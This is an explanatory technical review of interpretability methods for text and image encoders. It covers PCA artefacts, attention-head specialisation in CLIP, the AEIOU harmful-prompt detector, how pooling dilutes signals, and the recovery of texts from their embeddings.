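### Curves that come from the method

PCA can also produce a striking shape from data with no structure. In a random walk, each point is the previous point plus a random step. For a long walk in many dimensions, with time t running from 0 to 1, the coordinates on the first two components are close to cosine waves, apart from their scale:

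first coordinate = cos(πt)

second coordinate = cos(2πt) = 2 × (first coordinate)² − 1

The map of the first two components is a parabola, with what looks like a turning point halfway through. These components account for about 61% and 15% of the variance, so the map appears to summarise the data well. Plots of later components show more complicated loops called Lissajous curves. Shinn (2023), the subject of Dyer and Kording's commentary, extends the warning to smooth sequences, in which neighbouring points resemble each other. PCA of these sequences gives distorted versions of the same waves.

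Each layer adds a vector to the residual stream, so a PCA plot of one token's state through CLIP's 12 layers could bend into an arc even if the added vectors were unrelated.

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used PCA to map how small transformers changed during training. Some paths curved towards one solution before turning towards another. PCA can create such turns by itself, and the researchers accepted these as meaningful only because the models' error on unfamiliar tasks changed direction at the same time.

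### PCA on two benchmarks

Two benchmarks from 2025 compare PCA with other methods on language models that generate text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a direction can detect a concept in a passage, using 500 concepts, two versions of Gemma 2, and 144 training examples per concept. The score is the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

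| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 |
| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 |
| First principal component | 0.652 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild hidden states from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Like PCA, it learns its directions without labels. PCA scored below the standard sparse autoencoder at all four layers tested.

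Wu and colleagues calculated the principal component only from passages that contained the concept, which seems a poor way to find what distinguishes them from other passages. However, they found no significant difference when they included the other passages. In most cases, the largest source of variation was probably something other than the concept. The classifier that counts words did almost as well as the best methods, so most of these concepts were detectable from vocabulary alone.

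The autoencoder's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the feature was chosen using labels, which suggests that the main weakness was how the feature was chosen, not the set of features available. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reached a similar conclusion about using features to change a model's output. They found that autoencoders came close to fine-tuning on the same benchmark when features were chosen and labelled under supervision.

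Using labels to choose components helps PCA too. In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) let a training procedure select any combination of components instead of taking only the first. Keeping every component of a full set loses no information, because PCA then only rotates the axes. The researchers replaced the selected components with their values from another question and checked whether the model's answer changed as predicted. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers, on school science questions and on simple questions about an object's colour.

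| What the researchers replaced | Science: answer letter | Science: answer position | Colour: answer letter | Colour: answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for this test | 88 | 76 | 95 | 77 |
| Selected original dimensions | 82 | 63 | 84 | 63 |
| Selected principal components | 78 | 64 | 57 | 52 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 70 | 54 | 73 | 51 |
| The whole state | 63 | 43 | 61 | 44 |

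On the science questions, PCA outperformed the autoencoder by 8 and 10 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 10 points for the answer letter and 17 for its position. But PCA rarely improved on the model's original dimensions, which require no analysis.

PCA did much worse on the letter in the colour questions, scoring below even the whole state. Mueller and colleagues suspect that about 100 examples were too few to calculate good components. A sample of 100 states can vary in at most 99 directions, while each state in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers. PCA was 1 to 3 points behind the autoencoder on facts about cities and within a point of it on addition.

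None of the methods produced convincing evidence that the models carry a one when they add. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not represent the carried digit at all, or may do so in a form that no set of linear directions captures. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers later entries to the benchmark, reports substantial improvements from methods that use nonlinear functions.

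## Looking for meaning in individual attention heads

Probes and PCA maps usually treat a hidden state as a single vector, but that vector is a running sum to which each attention head so far has added its output. Researchers can also record each head's output before the layer adds it to the sum. If a head specialises in one kind of meaning, that meaning may be easier to find in the head's output than in the full hidden state.

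### Head roles in CLIP's image encoder

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) applied this idea to CLIP's image encoder, a transformer that cuts a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. The encoder's output comes from an extra class token, just as the text encoder's output comes from the EOS token.

"Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition" first looks for the parts of the image encoder that contribute directly to the output. It replaces a part's contribution with its average over many images, then measures how well CLIP still matches photographs to class names. In the large version of CLIP, replacing the contributions of all the MLP blocks lowers accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Replacing those of every attention layer except the last four also makes little difference,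 which leaves the 64 heads in those four layers to explain.

CLIP places images and texts in a shared space, so any sentence defines a direction there. TextSpan, the researchers' labelling method, uses this to describe a head:

1. Record the head's contribution for many images.
2. From a pool of 3,498 sentences written mostly by ChatGPT, pick the one along whose direction the contributions vary most.
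3. Remove that direction from the contributions and from the remaining sentences.
4. Repeat, up to 60 times.

The procedure resembles PCA, except that each component must be the direction of a sentence. For one head, the top descriptions included a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, so the researchers labelled it a shape head. The descriptions for other heads listed places, colours, textures, numbers of objects or letters of the alphabet. When the researchers kept only the part of each late head's output that its 60 sentences could describe, and replaced everything else with averages, CLIP still classified 72.8% of the photographs correctly.

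A list of sentences can look coherent by accident, as Bolukbasi and colleagues showed with random directions in BERT. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore tested the labels on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. CLIP often classifies the bird by its background. When they substituted averages for the contributions of all the heads they had labelled as location heads, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five attempts. The test is fair because the labels came from the text descriptions, not from performance on the birds. The gain was much smaller in the largest model, from 37.2% to 43.3%.

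The analysis measures only what a head adds directly to the output, not its effect through later layers. Gandelsman and colleagues found no clear role for some heads. Their pool of sentences may have lacked the right description, or some of these heads may have a coherent role only in combination with others.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, found evidence for the second explanation in a wider range of image encoders. A component could carry several features, and some features needed more than one component. In the larger models Swin and MaxViT, single components responded only weakly to any feature, but groups of them encoded features well. The researchers therefore scored every component-feature pair instead of assigning each component a role.

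*DeAR* (2026) sorts heads by a similar principle. It counts how a head's top descriptions divide among colour, shape, texture, object and location, and calculates the entropy of those shares. A head whose descriptions all concern colour has an entropy of zero, while an even split over the five categories gives 2.3 bits. *DeAR* classes heads with high entropy as generalists and those with intermediate entropy as mixed.

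The clearest case of specialisation so far is in heads that read text. If someone writes "Goose" across a photograph of a cat, CLIP may classify it as a goose. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) looks for the heads responsible in five versions of CLIP's image encoder. The researchers trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder that gives each late head its own set of features, then gave each feature two scores. The first measures how similar the images that activate the feature are. It can be low for a lettering feature, because those images may have nothing in common except the lettering. The second measures how much the feature depends on the patches that contain text. In late layers, the two scores largely agreed on which heads read letters. The researchers selected only the heads with extreme scores and left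 those in between unassigned.

They then stopped the selected heads from using information from the image patches. With heads chosen by the first score, average accuracy across the five models rose from 45.6% to 82.4% on one benchmark of pictures with misleading words, and fell from 81.5% to 80.5% on ordinary pictures. This is good evidence that the selected heads carry most of the misleading information. But lettering occupies particular patches of a picture, so it may be easier to isolate than a meaning such as harmfulness, which can depend on a whole sentence.

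### AEIOU, a detector built from every head

The main attempt to find harmful meaning in a text encoder's attention heads is AEIOU, the safety filter that Wang and colleagues illustrated with the two beach prompts. They worked mostly with Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, CLIP-L, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each and 768-dimensional hidden states.

Wang and colleagues start from PCA maps of more than 35,000 prompts. Harmful and harmless prompts overlapped considerably on a map of the pooled embeddings, but maps of single heads showed a distinct boundary between them in some heads. One head separated violent and hateful prompts, but not sexual ones, from harmless prompts, while another separated sexual and hateful prompts but not violent ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that some heads represent harmful meaning clearly, but that adding up the heads layer after layer mixes it with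 the rest of the prompt's content, so a filter should read the heads before the encoder combines them.

AEIOU does this in four steps:

1. Record what each of the 144 heads contributes at the EOS token.
2. For each head, use LDA on labelled training prompts to find the direction that best separates harmful from harmless contributions.
3. For a new prompt, project each head's contribution onto that head's direction.
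4. Average the 144 results and compare the average with a threshold chosen on the training prompts.

The researchers use the last token in T5 as well.

Wang and colleagues took their harmless prompts from the captions in MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They removed every caption with a sensitive word, which left 25,008. The harmful prompts included 4,703 from I2P, a set of prompts by users of an image-generation site, 500 from the forum 4chan, 1,343 from two other collections, and others that attack programs had produced to evade filters. They trained on 2,000 randomly chosen prompts and tested on the rest.

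| Detector | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEIOU on CLIP-L | 98.3% | 0.9% | 98.95% |
| AEIOU on T5 | 97.3% | 1.0% | 98.53% |
| GuardT2I | 71.0% | 7.8% | 86.86% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 47.6% | 1.2% | 85.90% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 29.8% | 0.1% | 82.20% |
| Latent Guard | 50.2% | 14.0% | 76.25% |

These rates imply that about a quarter of the test prompts were harmful, so a filter that approved everything would be about 75% accurate. AEIOU did far better than that, and its accuracy was only slightly lower, at 98.7%, when the training data contained no prompts designed to evade filters. It is also fast, taking 0.64 milliseconds per prompt on CLIP-L.

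AEIOU's method for calculating its directions is less clear than the description suggests. Each head works in 64 dimensions, so its contribution can vary in at most 64 directions even though it has 768 numbers. LDA needs to invert the within-class scatter matrix of those 768 numbers, but the matrix therefore has no inverse, however many prompts the researchers use. Wang and colleagues' formula for the scatter adds up squared lengths, which gives a single number instead of a matrix. Dividing by a single number doesn't change a direction, so the formula taken literally gives the difference of means. It may be shorthand for ordinary LDA with a correction.

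### What the average over heads measures

AEIOU's score is itself the output of a linear probe. If uₕ is the direction for head h, scaled to length 1, and cₕ is that head's contribution, the score is:

score = (1/144) × (sum, over all 144 heads, of uₕ · cₕ)

The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in all 144 head contributions. With 64 dimensions per head, the probe can use 144 × 64 = 9,216 independent features, 12 times as many as the pooled embedding has. It is less flexible than an ordinary probe with 9,216 weights, because AEIOU fits each head's direction separately and cannot adjust the heads' relative weights. But any advantage over the pooled embedding could come from the larger number of features, even if the heads are not a natural place to look for harm.

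A high average also reveals little about any single head. Suppose that in each of 144 heads, harmful prompts average +0.2 along the head's direction and harmless ones −0.2, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. For a single head, a threshold at zero classifies 58% of prompts correctly. If the variation is independent between heads, averaging all 144 reduces the standard deviation to 1/12, and the same threshold classifies 99% correctly. AEIOU could therefore reach its accuracy even if each head separated harmful from harmless prompts only weakly. Real heads share much of their variation, so averaging would help less, but AEIOU's accuracy alone does not show whether the signal comes from a few specialised heads or many weak ones.

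Wang and colleagues came closer to testing where meaning is located when they used the heads of one layer at a time. Many single layers still gave high accuracy. Middle layers did best in CLIP-L and in a larger CLIP, and later layers in T5. One layer of CLIP-L has 12 × 64 = 768 independent features, as many as the pooled embedding, so the larger feature count cannot be the whole explanation. However, the test combines 12 heads and does not compare them with the pooled embedding.

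The head-by-head PCA maps show less than they seem to. Overlap between the pooled embeddings in a PCA map does not show that a linear probe would fail on them. The maps may also make the heads look better separated than the pooled embeddings. A head's contribution varies in at most 64 directions, compared with up to 768 for a pooled embedding, so two components will often capture a larger share of the head's variation.

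### The missing comparison

Blending can make one head's signal harder to read. Suppose a head adds a value to the EOS state along some axis, and this value averages +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. A threshold at zero on this value alone classifies 97.7% of prompts correctly. Suppose a second head adds a value along the same axis that depends on the scene, with a standard deviation of 2. The sum then has a standard deviation of about 2.06 within each class, and the same threshold classifies only 69% correctly. A probe on the sum can do better only if another axis also carries information about the second head's value, so that the probe can subtract it. A probe on the separate heads doesn't have this problem, because it can read the first head's value directly.

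Researchers could test whether this happens in CLIP by training a linear probe on the pooled embedding, using the same 2,000 prompts, and comparing its accuracy with AEIOU's. The main paper reports no such probe. Its closest comparisons are with Latent Guard and GuardT2I, which also use the text encoder's output. But these are complete filters with their own designs, and Wang and colleagues do not report retraining them on the same prompts. Latent Guard, for example, passes the output through a small network and measures its similarity to a list of forbidden concepts, so its 76% accuracy is a poor guide to what a linear probe could do. *SafeGuider* (2025) builds its filter on the same encoder's EOS vector, although Wang and colleagues' argument suggests that this would be an unpromising choice.

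Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, come closest to supplying the missing result. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP's pooled embeddings to separate unsafe terms from ordinary harmless ones. It caught 94.5% of unsafe terms not seen in training and wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary terms. Much of the distinction is therefore linearly decodable from the pooled embedding, at least for short terms. But the classifier also wrongly flagged 27.0% of harmless terms on related subjects, such as combat sports, historical conflicts and medical emergencies.

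These figures are lower than AEIOU's, but the two studies used different texts, and MSCOCO captions without sensitive words should include few harmless captions that are easily mistaken for harmful ones. AEIOU might also flag many descriptions of boxing matches or emergency surgery. Only a test of both methods on the same prompts could show how much of the confusion comes from pooling.

### Captions against prompts

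In AEIOU's data, the source of a prompt almost completely determines its label. Harmless prompts are photo captions, while harmful ones are forum posts, requests typed into image generators and the output of attack programs. A probe could therefore do well by recognising photo captions, without representing harm. Similarly, a linear classifier could tell apart most of the text sources used by Bolukbasi and colleagues.

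Some of AEIOU's results would make sense if the probe relied partly on where a prompt came from. With only ten training prompts, five of each kind, it was 95.8% accurate. Five examples can hardly cover sexual, violent, hateful and self-harm content, but they may be enough to show how captions differ from everything else. AEIOU also caught 96.5% of the milder I2P prompts, compared with 2.4% for OpenAI Moderation and 59.3% for GuardT2I. Many I2P prompts are only weakly harmful. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2025) reports that when ten images were generated from each prompt, 32% of the images were unsafe, although 83% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image.

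Vocabulary is another shortcut. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark of prompts that lead to unsafe images, a keyword list detected 92.9% of the risky prompts. Wang and colleagues removed captions with sensitive words, so a filter using those words would never flag one of their harmless prompts. AEIOU's first-layer heads could work much like a word list. Each copies a weighted average of the token vectors into the EOS state, so projecting onto one direction gives each word at each position a fixed score and averages the scores by attention weight. Early layers did worse than middle ones in the single-layer test, which suggests that later processing adds useful information, though it could be about style as well as harm.

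The Wukong study also tested AEIOU on CoPro, a dataset whose safe prompts are copies of unsafe ones with the unsafe term replaced. The two classes therefore differ much less in source and style, although the test also included some MSCOCO captions. AEIOU was 70.1% accurate, compared with 75.6% for OpenAI Moderation. It also scored lower than OpenAI Moderation on I2P (73.0% against 74.9%) and on the researchers' own dataset (73.1% against 76.1%), whereas in Wang and colleagues' test it had scored almost 17 points higher.

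These figures are not directly comparable with the original 98.95%, because Liu, Zhang and Long labelled each prompt by whether one generated image was unsafe. The same prompt can produce a safe or an unsafe image depending on the random starting noise, so no text-only filter could be right every time. This limit also applies to OpenAI Moderation, so it does not by itself explain why the order reversed.

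AEIOU responds to harmful words to some extent. Wang and colleagues traced its score back to individual tokens with a calculation similar to attention rollout, then deleted the tokens that contributed most. Of 100 explicit prompts, 87 produced harmful images before the deletion and 5 did afterwards, so the method can find the harmful words in explicit prompts. A keyword list might find many of the same words, but the paper compares the method only with random deletion and with a ranking by similarity to the term "NSFW".

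### Removing the harmful direction

Wang and colleagues also tested whether their directions affect the image. For every token and every head, they subtracted part of the contribution that lay along the head's harmful direction:

new contribution = old contribution − β × (projection onto u) × u

Here u has length 1. With β = 0 nothing changes, and with β = 1 the head adds nothing along u. The encoder then computed its states from the altered contributions, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated a picture from those states. The researchers had found the directions at the EOS token and assumed they would also work at every other token.

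As β increased, the picture for "a beautiful naked woman" kept its composition until β reached 0.68, then changed abruptly. The woman gradually turned away and covered herself, and the final picture showed only her head and shoulders. For "a man with blood all over his face", the blood changed colour until it looked like oil and then faded, but dirty marks remained at β = 1. Across 100 prompts, the number of harmful images fell steadily, while the pictures matched the original prompts only slightly less well.

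This is stronger evidence than detection accuracy, because editing a direction that only separated captions from other prompts would be unlikely to add or remove a figure's clothes. The remaining marks suggest that some of the meaning lies outside the 144 directions, perhaps in the MLP blocks, which the researchers did not edit directly.

The experiment changes all the heads at once, at every token, so it does not locate harm in particular heads. It also lacks two useful controls. One would subtract random directions of the same size, to show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the encoder in general. Some disturbance is likely, since Wang and colleagues report that the edited states often fall outside the normal range and produce worse images. The other control would remove a single direction from the encoder's final token states. If that worked equally well, there would be little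 reason to think harmful meaning is more accessible in the heads than in the final states.

### Choosing the best of 144 heads

A researcher who searches many heads for one that represents harm can find one that appears to do so by chance. Suppose none of the 144 heads carries any information about harm, and the researcher tests each on the same 100 prompts, half of them harmful. Each head will average 50% accuracy with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the heads' errors are independent, the best one will typically score about 63%, but on new prompts it would fall back to 50%. The risk is greater if the researcher also used those 100 prompts to find each head's direction, because a direction in 64 dimensions can easily overfit 100 prompts.

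*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed each of the 144 heads in a CLIP image encoder, one at a time, and ranked the resulting encoders by their performance on an image-search task. The best removal increased the share of correct matches found by up to 1.2%. Because this improvement is small and was the best of 144 attempts, it needs to be confirmed on data not used to select it.

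This problem doesn't affect AEIOU's overall accuracy, because that uses every head. It does affect the maps of selected heads if readers take them as evidence that a particular head handles violence or sex. Each map shows thousands of prompts, so a clear boundary is unlikely to be chance, but the heads shown may be far from typical.

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) used a sounder procedure on Mistral-7B, a model that generates text. They ranked its heads by how well the vectors for country names accounted for the variation in each head's output, using only training questions from a quiz dataset. They then reversed the sign of the top heads' contributions and tested the model on separate questions. Reversing eight heads, 0.8% of the total, noticeably reduced accuracy on questions whose answer was a country, while accuracy on other questions declined more gradually.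 As a control, they repeated the test with ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads from the same layers, and found no significant effect.

They also applied the method to toxic language. Reversing 32 selected heads cut the number of toxic responses to 66% of the original on one set of prompts and 49% on another, while reversing 32 random heads typically gave 113% and 95%. The selected heads therefore had a specific effect on toxic output, although it took a group of them to produce it. Wang and colleagues did not run a comparable test on single heads or small groups in CLIP's text encoder, and they leave the roles of individual heads to future work.

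## How pooling turns many token vectors into one

AEIOU measures the outputs of attention heads before the encoder combines them. Search engines and many filters use the final pooled embedding instead, so a harmful five-token phrase must have a detectable effect on a single vector, however long the rest of the text is. Averaging the token vectors weakens that effect by an easily calculated amount, unless attention has already spread it to other tokens.

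### Five pooling rules

Let h₁, …, hₙ be the final hidden states of a text's n tokens, excluding padding, and let p be the pooled embedding.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean pooling | p = (1/n) × (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) |
| Last-token pooling | p = hₙ |
| CLS pooling | p = h₁ |
| Max pooling | number k of p = the largest value of number k in any of h₁ to hₙ |
| Attention pooling | p = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ, with aⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / (sum, over all tokens i, of exp(q · hᵢ)) |

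Most current sentence-embedding models use mean pooling. CLIP uses last-token pooling, which suits its causal mask. CLS pooling is named after BERT's classification token, the first token in the input. Attention pooling uses a learned query vector q and positive weights aⱼ that add up to 1.

Last-token and CLS pooling use a single token's vector without averaging. But the encoder's attention heads have already mixed weighted averages of the other tokens into that vector, so a short phrase may contribute little to it even before pooling.

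### A probe on an average

With mean pooling, a linear probe's score on the whole text is the average of the scores it would give the individual tokens:

w · p + b = (1/n) × (sum, over all tokens j, of [w · hⱼ + b])

This follows from writing out p and multiplying each term by w. The same argument gives a weighted average for attention pooling.

With max pooling, a linear probe's score on the pooled vector can differ from the highest token score. Two tokens with states (1, 0) and (0, 1) each score 1 on a probe with weights (1, 1), but their max-pooled vector is (1, 1), which scores 2. Some detectors therefore score each token first and take the maximum of the scores, instead of max pooling the states.

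Suppose a probe gives +8 to each of five harmful tokens and −2 to every other token, and flags a text when the average is above zero. The average for n tokens is:

(5 × 8 − 2 × (n − 5)) / n = 50/n − 2

The pooled score is +0.5 for a text of 20 tokens, zero for one of 25 and −1.75 for one of 200. All three texts contain the same five harmful tokens, and a probe applied to each token separately would detect them every time.

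Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point. A harmless text averages −2, so the harmful phrase raises the average by 50/n. If token scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 2, the average has a standard deviation of about 2/√n. At 20 tokens the phrase adds 2.5 against random variation of 0.45, and at 200 tokens it adds 0.25 against 0.14. At 2,000 tokens it adds 0.025, which is less than the random variation of 0.045. Real texts are probably harder to classify, because a text's topic can shift all its token scores together, and averaging doesn't remove that shift.

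Attention pooling only postpones the problem. If the query gives each harmful token 100 times the weight of any other token, the average in the example reaches zero at 2,005 tokens instead of 25. The weights must add up to 1, so each extra token reduces the weight left for the harmful ones.

The maximum token score stays at +8 at any length, but a longer text has more harmless tokens that could exceed the threshold by chance. If one harmless token in 1,000 does so, and the scores are independent, a detector that uses the maximum wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts with 20 tokens, 18% with 200 and 86% with 2,000.

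### Texts whose parts differ

Length is only part of the problem. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that what matters more is how much the parts of a text differ from one another. Their dilution theorem treats a text as k sentence vectors v₁ to v_k, each scaled to length 1, with the average μ as the pooled embedding. The distance between two vectors is 1 minus their cosine similarity. If D is the mean distance between two different sentences, the mean distance between a sentence and the pooled embedding is:

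1 − √(1 − ((k − 1)/k) × D)

The cosine similarity between a sentence and the average is (vᵢ · μ) / |μ|, where |μ| is the length of μ. Averaging vᵢ · μ over all the sentences gives μ · μ = |μ|², so the mean similarity is |μ| and the mean distance is 1 − |μ|.

The remaining step is to find |μ|, whose square is the average of vᵢ · vⱼ over all k² ordered pairs. The k pairs that match a sentence with itself contribute 1 each, and the other k(k − 1) pairs contribute 1 − D on average:

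|μ|² = [k + k(k − 1)(1 − D)] / k² = 1 − ((k − 1)/k) × D

In this formula, the average distance between the sentences and their pooled embedding depends much more on how varied the sentences are than on how many there are. With ten sentences and a mean pairwise distance of 0.5, |μ|² is 0.55 and |μ| is 0.74, so the sentences lie on average 0.26 from their pooled embedding. A thousand equally varied sentences would lie only slightly further away, at 0.29, but ten sentences with a mean pairwise distance of 0.8 would lie 0.47 away.

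The theorem concerns the average sentence, and the average can be badly misleading for harmful content. If nine identical harmless sentences are pooled with one harmful sentence whose embedding is at right angles to theirs, the harmful sentence is 0.89 away from the pooled embedding, while each harmless one is less than 0.01 away. The mean distance is only 0.09, which wrongly suggests that pooling preserved all ten sentences well.

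Averaging also makes the embeddings of different texts more similar. If sentences have a mean pairwise distance of 0.5 and each text combines ten of them at random, the dot product of two pooled embeddings is still about 0.5, but each embedding's squared length shrinks to 0.55. Their cosine similarity is therefore about 0.5/0.55 = 0.91, and the distance between texts falls from 0.5 to 0.09. Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which texts become more similar as each combines more sentences.

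The dilution theorem was tested on bge-large, a widely used embedding model, with sentences from scientific abstracts. Each group had ten sentences, which were consecutive, non-adjacent or completely random, and there were 200 groups of each kind. The model encoded each group as one text and each sentence separately. The more the sentences in a group differed, the further their vectors lay from the vector for the whole group, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

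A further experiment separated the effect of length from that of variety. Repeating a sentence ten times moved the vectors for different texts only a little closer together, while combining each sentence with nine random ones moved them about three times as much. In a search test with 1,000 sentences as queries, the best match was almost always the expected text when the texts were repeated sentences, but at most about 70% of the time when they mixed different ones. This test may exaggerate the effect of mixing, because several mixed texts can contain the query sentence and the scoring counts only one of them as correct.

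The theorem assumes plain averaging of sentence vectors that the model computed separately. In a real encoder, each token's state already depends on the rest of the text, so the averaged states differ from those the sentence would have alone. Gao and colleagues extend the argument to CLS pooling by treating it as a weighted average, which ignores the residual path, the value-output matrices and the MLP blocks. That is a large simplification, because attention weights alone describe poorly what a layer of BERT does. The correlation of 0.88 suggests that the theorem predicts the right direction in practice, but it doesn't confirm the exact distances.

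### When averaging loses little

Yet mean pooling works well in practice. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, looked for the damage it should do. An average records the centre of a text's token vectors but not how they spread around it, so two texts with quite different token vectors could end up with nearly the same pooled embedding. Their collapse score measures how far this happens for a pair of texts:

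collapse score = (1 − distance between averages) × distance between spreads

Both distances run from 0 to 1. With each average scaled to length 1, the distance between averages is |μ₁ − μ₂|² / 4. The distance between spreads compares the covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ of the two sets of token vectors:

distance between spreads = trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½) / 4

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the two sets vary along the same axes, the formula reduces to squaring the difference between their standard deviations on each axis, adding up the squares, and dividing by 4. The score is high only when the two sets have similar averages but different spreads.

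Hara and colleagues calculated it for all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 Wikipedia texts. They compared pretrained models with versions that they or other developers had contrastively fine-tuned. Contrastive fine-tuning pulls the embeddings of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart.

| Pretrained model | Its collapse score | Fine-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.396 | SimCSE 0.193, E5-base 0.029, GTE-base 0.018 |
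| MiniLM | 0.242 | all-MiniLM 0.313, E5-small 0.099, GTE-small 0.055 |
| MPNet | 0.117 | all-mpnet 0.100 |
| nomic-bert | 0.139 | nomic-embed 0.122 |

The score fell in every case but one, and for GTE, a descendant of BERT, it fell almost to zero. Passages from a web-search collection gave similar results, though on these nomic-embed also scored worse than the model it came from.

The fine-tuned encoders avoid collapse by making the token vectors within a text more alike. In both BERT and GTE, attention tends to pull a text's token vectors together. The residual path counteracts this by adding spread, but it adds much less in GTE's last layer than in BERT. Hara and colleagues suggest that the reason is training, which acts only on the average of the token vectors, so the features that distinguish a text are most useful when the average reflects them reliably. They leave a full explanation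 to future work.

These findings are compatible with Gao and colleagues' because they concern different steps. The collapse score measures what the final averaging discards from the token vectors that reach it. If attention has already given all the tokens in a text nearly the same vector, averaging them can lose hardly anything. The score doesn't show whether that shared vector still records one harmful sentence among ten. Gao and colleagues' measurements, which compare whole texts with sentences encoded alone, come closer to showing this.

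A low collapse score is therefore weak evidence that a pooled embedding has kept a particular detail. An encoder that gave every token in every text the same vector would have a perfect score of zero but be useless. The choice of texts also matters, because most pairs of random Wikipedia texts have different subjects and their averages should be easy to tell apart, unlike those of two beach prompts that differ by one word. Still, across the twelve models, lower scores went with better results on a benchmark of 41 embedding tasks (rank correlation −0.68), so the score seems to capture something useful about an encoder as a whole.

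In the earlier example, attention could turn five tokens at +8 into 200 tokens at +1, raising the average from −1.75 to +1. An encoder will do this only if its training rewarded carrying that kind of information to other tokens.

### Recovering a text from its vector

A pooled embedding can contain a surprising amount of detail. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, reconstructed texts from their embeddings alone, with a method they call Vec2Text:

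1. A trained model guesses the text from the embedding.
2. The original encoder computes the embedding of the guess.
3. A second model receives both embeddings, their difference and the guess, and writes a corrected text.
4. The last two steps repeat, up to 50 times.

For 32-token texts encoded with GTR-base, the method's initial guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds, it reconstructed 40.6% of the texts exactly, and keeping several candidates at each round raised this to 92.0%. The result depends heavily on how thoroughly the method searches, so a failed reconstruction is poor evidence that the information is missing from the vector.

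Longer texts were harder to recover. For OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings, the method exactly recovered 60.9% of texts about 32 tokens long, but only 8.0% of those about 81 tokens long. It still recovered most of the words in the longer texts. The overlap between the original and reconstructed tokens, scored out of 100, fell only from 96 to 84. On unfamiliar collections with texts of about 128 tokens, the overlap was between 51 and 65.

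Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the method to newer commercial encoders, using texts of 60 to 80 characters and at most five rounds of correction. When differences in capitalization are ignored, the method recovered 47.4% of health instructions and 24.5% of general instructions from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, compared with 14.8% and 11.1% from GTR-base. They note that many health questions share stock phrases, such as asking for the symptoms of something, which may make them easier to guess. They trained each attack only once, so the ranking of the encoders is tentative.

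Inversion, like the proof that language models give different prompts different states, shows that information is present. It also provides a practical way to extract that information. But it reveals little about what a linear probe could read, because Vec2Text is a large nonlinear model trained on English text that can query the encoder any number of times. The details it relies on also seem fragile. Morris and colleagues added small amounts of random noise to the embeddings, and at one noise level search quality fell by only 2% while the reconstruction score fell to 13% of its original value. Search evidently does not need most of the fine detail that allows exact reconstruction.

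CLIP's text embeddings can be inverted too. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) searched for texts whose embeddings matched those of 100 photo captions. The reconstructions were better on every measure when the encoder had been further trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input. How much of a text can be recovered from its embedding therefore depends on the encoder's training as well as the vector's size.

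### Word relations in CLIP's vector

In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) tested which kinds of meaning a pooled embedding keeps. They trained a T5 decoder to rebuild web captions from each encoder's embeddings, then tested it on short prompts about people and animals. Many combinations were unusual, such as a crab lifting a rhino, so that the decoder could not just guess a likely sentence. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the decoder rebuilt word for word, with an example of each type.

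| Type of prompt | CLIP, base | CLIP, large | Sentence-BERT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an orange cat" | 38.2 | 81.8 | 91.8 |
| "a cat and a dog" | 13.4 | 48.4 | 56.0 |
| "a cat chasing a dog" | 6.6 | 37.2 | 48.8 |
| "an orange cat and a brown dog" | 17.8 | 23.6 | 32.8 |
| "a cat to the left of a dog" | 6.2 | 17.8 | 44.8 |
| "a cat that is not yawning" | 6.8 | 7.8 | 19.4 |
| "two cats" | 0.3 | 3.0 | 37.3 |

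The average over all types except counting and negation was 13.2% for the base version of CLIP, 28.5% for the large version and 41.6% for the Sentence-BERT model. The decoder's typical errors were attaching an adjective to the wrong noun and swapping the participants. For example, it decoded the Sentence-BERT vector for "a dentist after examining an ape" as an ape examining a dentist.

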